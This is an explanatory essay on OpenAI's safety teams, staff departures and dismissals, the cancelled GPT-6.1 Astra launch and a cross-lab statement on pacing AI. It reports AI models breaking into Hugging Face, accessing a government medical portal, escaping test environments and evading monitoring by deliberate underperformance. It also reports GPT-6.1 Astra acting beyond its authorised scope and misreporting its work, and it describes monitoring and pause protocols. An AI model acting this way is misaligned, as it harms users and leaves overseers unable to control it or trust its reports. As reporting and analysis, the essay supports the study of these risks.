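In September 2024 Altman announced that Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher, would lead a new OpenAI team called Mission Alignment. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team had closed. OpenAI transferred its seven members to other teams and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist".

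Mission Alignment and Superalignment had different jobs, although TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* treats Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor. Superalignment had about 25 researchers at the end and a technical problem to solve, while Mission Alignment existed to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* notes that Achiam said Mission Alignment's research was "wrapping up", and the reports describe no fight over the team's resources. Its closure may reflect how much the company valued that work, but it is much weaker evidence of conflict than the end of Superalignment.

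The larger reorganisation came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Zeff reported for *WIRED* that OpenAI's safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to influence models and launches earlier and more directly. Achiam announced the same week that he was leaving, after nine years researching safety.

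Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment, so the change did not simply put safety researchers under someone from the capabilities side. It should have brought them closer to the people training the models. Critics worried that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and may find it harder to delay a product. Safety researchers could get on better with their colleagues and still have less chance of stopping a launch that those colleagues and their shared boss want.

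The fourth team was Preparedness, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in 2024, and a later head left the post to become an intern on a health-care applications team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said separate research leaders handled cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and all reported to Jain.

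The two accounts differ less than they seem to. They disagree over whether Preparedness still existed as a team, but the *Financial Times* had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were taking over each subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. TNW sets out the arguments for and against dividing the work this way. Specialists who sit with the engineers may get warnings acted on sooner, whereas a central team can end up just filing them. But when several teams share responsibility, no single team sees every risk together, and outsiders have more trouble finding out who decided a model was safe enough.

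OpenAI had also strengthened Preparedness a few months earlier by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run it. After the reorganisation, he stayed to work on AI systems that improve themselves, a narrower but still substantial job. The closures did not leave OpenAI without safety researchers, since it had about 200 safety staff under a broad definition, according to reports from early 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing alignment tests.

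A company can hire many people to test products and build safeguards while giving less computing power and freedom to researchers who study problems several years away. Altman and Brockman announced roughly this shift in 2024. If it happened, Leike was right that OpenAI had abandoned a priority, and the company can also truthfully say that it still invests in safety.

### Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, David Robinson announced in an essay for *The Atlantic* that he was resigning from OpenAI after three and a half years. His complaint was about how the company worked rather than about one team. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 releases of frontier models, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

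Robinson thought better procedures would not be enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next, which left too little room for care. Under what the company calls "iterative deployment", it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

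One of his examples came from OpenAI's own account of an incident after it tightened security following the Hugging Face attack. A model in training got round its limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as its designers had intended. Such an alert is useful if somebody can respond in time, but it is a poor last defence against a system that acts faster than people.

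Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or finance. That criticism applies equally to the safety teams. He also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone built much stronger models, partly because models may recognise tests and behave differently during them.

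OpenAI said it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, some commenters mocked Robinson's essay as another resignation letter from someone whose shares had vested, and others suspected a publicity stunt ahead of OpenAI's stock market listing. A defender replied that people without money can't afford to speak out. Robinson's finances may help explain when he left, but they have no bearing on whether the monitoring system failed to shut down a model.

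Robinson did not describe the builders as opponents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing, "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices." Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he told NPR the culture was broken. His essay is therefore evidence of a dispute over the company's direction and pace, in which well-meaning colleagues on both sides can take part in something he considers reckless.

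Robinson also drew support from Christiano, the RLHF researcher, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks before and had written that rapidly improving AI posed a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if this was true, the time for trial and error was over. Christiano evidently thought he could do something about the risk by joining the company's board as Robinson was preparing to leave.

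### Three dismissals

Two days before the essay appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not say what the information was. Nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

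The three fired researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They feared that the way the company had talked about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). They also asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

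ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what each side said. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

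OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that its work required a high degree of trust. The public can't test either account without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Achiam, who had left by then, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he said the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging whether such damaging action was justified.

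In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaks, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team, while Pavel Izmailov had spent time on safety but was then working on reasoning. Izmailov's firing is weak evidence that OpenAI also enforced confidentiality against people outside safety jobs.

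A rule that applies to everyone can still be harder on safety researchers. Someone who makes a model better at programming seldom needs to tell an outside organisation how, but someone who helps METR investigate an incident may have to explain how the model, the test environment and the monitoring worked. The more a company relies on outside evaluators, the more of its safety staff will handle secrets when working with outsiders. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors the following month, which could clarify what employees may share, though those who remember what happened in October may still share less than they are allowed to.

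### Where the senior leavers went

Several of these people later joined other companies that build powerful AI, which they would have had little reason to do if they had left because they objected to building it.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
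| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, worked on ChatGPT and alignment | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Independent policy research |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | 2024 | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Andrea Vallone | Safety research on mental health | Late 2025 | Anthropic |

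Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, its closest rival, within weeks and continued to work on alignment there. Weng, OpenAI's former head of safety systems, went into business with Murati at Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab. As an OpenAI executive, Murati had helped to turn down Superalignment's requests, so Weng's move is harder to explain than Leike's if safety and capabilities researchers are hostile camps. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

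These choices suggest that many of those who left objected more to OpenAI's management or priorities than to capabilities research. They may still have been unhappy with the AI race, since a researcher who wants to study the most powerful models has few possible employers and may join one reluctantly. Brundage chose to work outside the industry, and Kokotajlo went on to forecast AI's development at a non-profit.

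The fight over Superalignment's computing power comes closest to a conflict between safety and capabilities researchers. A processor running an alignment experiment can't also train the next product, so capabilities researchers may have benefited from every refusal, whether or not they asked for it. McGrew, who relayed the refusals, led research. Kokotajlo also warned that the majority of the staff and their incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable inside OpenAI, which would make dissent harder even if no one intended that.

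But the reports connect only executives with the refusals, and no one has described capabilities researchers campaigning against the team or trying to take its processors. When Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned in May 2024, she suggested that the company was sowing divisions among its teams, according to Fortune (2024). The later disputes have even less to do with capabilities researchers. Brundage objected to limits on publishing and to the AI race, Robinson to the company's culture, and the three dismissed researchers to how OpenAI had treated their contacts with outsiders.

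## When safety tests stopped a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in alignment tests. This decision is better evidence of what safety staff can do when their findings conflict with a launch than OpenAI's earlier disputes over teams, computing power and confidentiality, because it concerned a product due on sale within weeks.

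### Incidents and pauses in the summer

In June, an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools on its own, gained access to Australia's Medicare portal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to Fortune (2026), the July attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated.

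Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models at Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, had escaped their test environments. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

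Both companies paused some training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the Hugging Face attack the company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

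The pauses gave safety work some priority over other research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment experiments into its new, more secure environments first, while many other experiments waited. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams together. Unless the teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, all of them, including the researchers who want the experiment to finish, are expected to pause the activity.

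This computing power was probably easier to get than Superalignment's, because OpenAI needed the monitoring to safely resume experiments that its capabilities researchers wanted to run.

### What the tests found

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to replace it in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and to handle harder tasks with less human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

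Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain said it also fell short in how it described its work to users. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Journal*, says the model also used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission.

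The two faults are worse together. If a programmer asks the model to repair one file and the model also changes the settings of a shared database, the programmer can undo the change as long as the model reports it. If the model mentions only the repair, the change might go unnoticed until something breaks.

The improvement on laziness may be connected to the overstepping. Training a model not to give up before a job is done could also make it more likely to ignore limits that stand in its way. Jain did not say this had happened, but Anthropic had partly blamed a similar fault for its own models' break-ins.

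Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work either, so capabilities researchers at OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to fix both faults. The cancellation would be stronger evidence of safety prevailing over business if the model had been dangerous but customers had liked using it.

OpenAI said it would concentrate on making its next models safer. It planned to keep GPT-6.1's base model for later versions of GPT-6, Jasper Jackson reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month after GPT-6.1 was due, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The short gap would make sense if the faults came from post-training and more post-training could correct them, but also if the company had lowered its safety standard. Outsiders would need both models' test scores to tell which explanation is right.

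### Who decides under OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It is a safety framework for "severe harm", which means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, but the 2025 version gives this procedure:

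1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on every frontier model before release. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, in order to see everything a determined criminal might get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold. It can ask for a closer investigation, such as tests by outside experts.
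3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections they plan and how well these work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.
4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decision. The committee has had the authority to delay a launch since 2024, according to Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

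Safety staff test models and give advice in this procedure, but they can't veto a release. If executives rejected a recommendation to hold a model back, only the board committee could still stop the release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors, including the committee's members, to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions, not shareholders' financial interests.

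Any other employee can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. A capabilities researcher who thought a model was being released too early could do both.

The procedure also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

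This procedure may not be what stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Its thresholds apply to a model's capabilities, but the two evaluations Astra failed measured its behavior. The framework puts deception under "Undermining Safeguards", one of several areas OpenAI studies without setting a release threshold. If a model with dangerous abilities also tends to deceive, the safeguards have to work despite the deception. But a model could mislead programmers about their files without reaching any threshold.

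However, OpenAI had introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that Astra and similar models must pass before anyone in the company uses them. Jain may have applied that standard or a separate one for public release, but did not say in the statement which it was or who made the final decision. Most likely, safety staff reported bad results and executives accepted them. That would show that the staff have influence, but not that they could have stopped the release if executives had disagreed.

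The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework says that the company will halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra's cyber abilities were at the Critical level. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the announcement.

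OpenAI wrote the new requirements, which may well have been adequate, but it also judged whether its own work met them and began revising the framework at the same time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had objected that the document does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn’t much of a commitment".

### A working safety check or a judge in its own case

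The cancellation supports the view that safety testing is an ordinary part of building a model and can stop a product. OpenAI cancelled the launch the day before its annual developers' conference, where it might have announced the model. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response. Jackson expected sceptics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so OpenAI had reason to expect the announcement to hurt the company.

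But going without one upgrade was a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than withholding a whole generation of models would have been. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had plenty of new products.

According to Nolan, OpenAI had already begun training a larger model on 28 August, which it described to reporters as significantly more powerful than Astra. Cancelling GPT-6.1 did not in itself slow that model. But by late September the company had also suspended the training in which its most capable models learn to use tools, so it was restricting some development as well as one release.

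That matters because the summer's worst incidents happened before release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been on sale, so keeping it off the market would have protected nobody. Jain seemed to recognise this. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain told reporters OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that’s in the company" or in users' hands. For anyone mainly worried about models escaping from tests, power over training and internal use matters more than power over launches.

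Jackson credits OpenAI with a good decision but argues that no private company should be making it. He cites OpenAI's repeated failures to contain its models and the weeks it apparently took to tell Australian officials that an agent had accessed government medical data. His other argument applies to any company. Having the best model on the market is very profitable, and even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors may use each delay to catch up or pull ahead. He therefore wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

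California and the European Union already impose some requirements, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets them. But Jackson is asking for a government decision before each release, which would need officials with the expertise and access to make it. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can do the testing. On the day the cancellation became public, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was uncertain of this and also attacked targets it had described as real.

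OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 for exceeding its authority but kept selling GPT-6, which also did so in the institute's tests. There may be a good explanation, since GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 on OpenAI's own evaluations and a simulation can exaggerate the danger. But the public has to trust OpenAI's judgment that GPT-6's misbehaviour is acceptable and GPT-6.1's is not. Jackson is right about that weakness, which would remain even if everyone at OpenAI had acted in good faith. Robinson complained about rushed launches the following month.

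### Two releases that went ahead

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o after safety staff had complained about the testing. The *Washington Post* reported in July that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

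The staff in 2024 objected to the process and mostly expected the model to pass. They had no failed test to show their executives, while Jain had two evaluations on which the new model did worse than the old one. Executives can refuse a request for more time more easily than they can ignore a bad result, which they might have to explain after an accident. By September 2026 they had also seen real accidents, whereas in 2024 the danger that the tests were meant to detect was still largely hypothetical.

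A bad result doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In tests of whether it could evade monitoring, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's new design, which does part of its reasoning outside ordinary language, had alarmed AI safety researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that press coverage had caused undue alarm and that they had limited how far the model used this design. The researchers' alarm doesn't show that OpenAI's own safety staff opposed the release.

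OpenAI could respond to the monitoring problem by adding other protections, such as stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model did during internal use. Extra monitoring might have caught GPT-6.1's false reports, but it would not have made the model's reports accurate. Restoring GPT-6 Astra's readable reasoning might have required a different design and new pretraining, whereas OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1's base model and train it to behave better.

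## A statement signed by both groups

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a joint statement warning about the speed of AI development. Some of them train the most powerful models, and others test those models for dangers. The statement is evidence that the two groups share some views, though it was short and cautious enough for people to sign without agreeing on much else.

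### The request

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of about 150 words, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would build better ones. Progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

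The signers did not ask any company to pause or slow down, either immediately or at a stated point in the future. They also did not say what the tools would be, how fast was too fast, or who would decide when to use them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the companies want government-backed rules that bind all of them at once, with a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Without verification, a company that slowed down would have to trust that its rivals had too.

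Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had also helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Who signed

A copy of the full list that a GitHub user saved on the evening of 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The statement's own site showed 1,171 soon afterwards, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July. By 2 August there were 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In September Nolan still put the total at "more than 1,300", so most signatories had signed within a week.

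The table compares the first list with the number of people who named each company as their employer on LinkedIn that day. Andrew Trask collected those headcounts, and Mowshowitz quotes them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Signatories, 28 July | Share of the list | Share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
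| Google | 191 | 17 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Meta | 62 | 5 per cent | No headcount |
| Others | 18 | 2 per cent | No headcount |

The Google figure is probably too high for Google DeepMind, because the headcount seems to cover only that laboratory while the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. Across the three companies with headcounts, about 4 per cent of staff signed. But LinkedIn may overstate their headcounts. Olson's March total for the same three companies and xAI was just over 11,000, less than half the LinkedIn figure, and would put the share near 10 per cent. Mowshowitz observed that xAI was the one conspicuous absence from the list.

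So at least nine in ten employees did not sign. Some will have disagreed, and others may have feared for their jobs or thought the statement too weak. Many had probably never been asked, since rumours of a petition reached the public only on the morning it appeared. But after several days of news coverage, with the list still open, only 190 more people had signed, so not having heard of it can't explain most of the missing signatures.

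Senior staff from both capabilities and safety signed the statement. OpenAI's signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research, and Saachi Jain, who explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 two months later. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, both signed. Anthropic's signatories included the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, Amodei, Kaplan, and the heads of pretraining and of the programming tool Claude Code. Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, also signed.

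Further down the list, it is hard to tell who does what. Many people gave no title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", which OpenAI and Anthropic use for engineers and researchers of every kind. On a rough count, 145 of the 867 named signatories, or one in six, gave a title that shows what kind of work they do. About 50 of them work on safety or security, 40 on training or infrastructure, and 45 in product, sales or operations. The remaining dozen or so lead companies. These proportions may not hold for the other five-sixths, because safety researchers signing a statement about safety have more reason than others to mention their job.

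The earlier headcounts are firmer evidence that people outside the safety teams must have signed too. Even if all 373 safety staff in Olson's count had signed, roughly 680 of the 1,054 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have had other jobs. If the companies had doubled their safety staff between March and July, and all of them had signed, that would still leave about 300 signatories with other jobs. Some of these people sell software or recruit staff, so not all of them are capabilities researchers.

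### What they wanted

Seventy signatories had added public comments by the end of the first day, all in a personal capacity. Two from Anthropic, one working on capabilities and the other on safety, describe the same problem. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining, wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month, and that it seemed "prudent to have the ability to slow down deliberately". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months" and would eventually face problems that needed more time.

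Others went much further than the statement. A pretraining researcher at OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every future that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. A misalignment specialist at the same company thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban on AI development. An operations manager at Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them.

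Some signed despite serious doubts. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, described deliberate pacing as "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be needed, but said nobody could safely invent it during a crisis. A senior scientist at Google thought it might do more harm than good, but would rather see a bad idea planned carefully than carried out in a panic. Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher at OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".

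The signatories even meant different things by "pace". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that he and most of the signatories he knew meant a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". He wanted to prevent an explosion in the speed of research, not return to the speed of 2025. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Ball and an Anthropic signatory who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40 per cent.

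These differences don't divide safety researchers from capabilities researchers. The pretraining researcher wanted a slowdown soon, while the veteran safety researcher worried about too much government. The comments are better evidence than the signatures that the two groups aren't hostile camps, because signatories wrote the comments in their own words. But only about 6 per cent of signatories commented, and they presumably had stronger views than the rest.

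In August a signatory who had spent years on capabilities at OpenAI wrote that alignment had once seemed premature and now felt like "the most critical thing facing us". Yo Shavit, a safety advocate at the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit side, welcomed this and agreed, but complained that management had not caught up. By Shavit's estimate, about 20 of more than 1,000 researchers at OpenAI were working on alignment for AI that improves itself. The 200 or so safety staff in press reports are a much broader group. Shavit thought that OpenAI's leaders would have to move people off other projects, and doubted they would unless enough researchers pushed for it "with their voices and feet".

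### The mild wording

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, reviewed the statement clause by clause. He was glad it existed and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". But he objected to the opening, where the signatories say only that a better future is "not guaranteed". He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large. He also found "address emerging risks" ambiguous, because an outsider might think of models breaking out of test environments while a signatory might mean machines replacing humanity. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control".

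Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording, arguing that the word "stop" would have put off many signers. He is probably right, but that also means each signature proves little. The organisers gathered a thousand names by leaving out the points that would have divided the signers. The text doesn't cover release dates, computing power or who works on what, so Ana and Ben could both have signed it and gone back to arguing about a two-month delay.

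Later events at OpenAI support this. The signers included David Robinson, the three safety researchers whom the company dismissed in October, and Chen and Pachocki, who led its research. In July they all wanted governments to be able to slow AI down one day, but that agreement did not settle how OpenAI should run its launches or what its staff could tell outsiders.

### Asking the government to act

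A common reply to the signatories was that they could just stop. The software executive Steven Sinofsky's version, as given in The AI Daily Brief's survey of reactions, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". In the newsletter's view, co-founders and chief scientists could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition themselves, and to people outside the industry "competitive pressure" would sound like not wanting to give up money while others kept earning it.

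The signatories answer that they face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Suppose that racing earns a company 30 points, a catastrophe takes 100 points from each company, and each company that races adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If both slow down, each scores zero. If only one races, it scores 10 on average (30 minus 20% of 100), and its rival scores minus 20. If both race, each scores minus 10, which is worse than if both had slowed down but better than slowing down alone.

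But the dilemma disappears if the danger is great enough. If the added risk is 35 points, a company that races alone scores minus 5, which is worse than slowing down with its rival. If the rival races anyway, racing too scores minus 40 and slowing down scores minus 35. Slowing down is the better choice in both cases. The researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the situation was already like this after the Hugging Face attack, and that it was not rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. One company's decision to stop would also make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz was not convinced that things had gone that far, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

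"You could just stop" is therefore a strong objection to signatories who think the danger is extreme, but a weak one to those who think it is moderate or still some way off. The risk also affects a company's calculation only if its leaders believe in it. If Anthropic's leaders estimate the risk at 35 points and a rival's leaders estimate it at five, the rival will keep racing.

A more practical reason to involve the government is that competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products may break antitrust law, as signatories at both Google and OpenAI mentioned. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, still wanted the companies to begin designing a mechanism before the government got involved.

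Some critics suspected the large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller ones out, and others asked why China would slow down. Robert O'Callahan, a senior engineer at Google who signed, answered both in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He also argued that China's leading AI companies publish their models for anyone to download, so the world would notice if they stopped. That is true of finished models, but a company could publish those and keep a better one for its own research, where automated AI development would happen. O'Callahan accepted that an agreement would need verification on both sides and would be very hard to build. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic commented on the statement with a link to his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He is fairly pessimistic about both regulation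 within a country and international restraint, but more hopeful about regulation.

### What a signature cost

Signing was easiest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed and the company declared its support. OpenAI also endorsed the statement, saying the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control the tools and decide whether to use them. Employees of either company who signed were publicly agreeing with management. A reader of Mowshowitz's post contrasted this with the November 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff to bring Altman back, which worked because it put pressure on the people in charge.

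Employees of Google and Meta had less public support from their employers. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), although senior people at both companies signed. The weaker support may partly explain why a smaller share of Google's staff signed than of Anthropic's, but Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI.

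Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which they had no reason to do if signing carried no risk. Dozens of them work at Anthropic, so fear of annoying the chief executive can't explain every case. They may have wanted to avoid strangers online, or to keep their prospects open with a later employer. Most of the other signatories risked little by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up for safety. The signatures are better evidence of belief, since nobody had to sign.

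### The response in Washington

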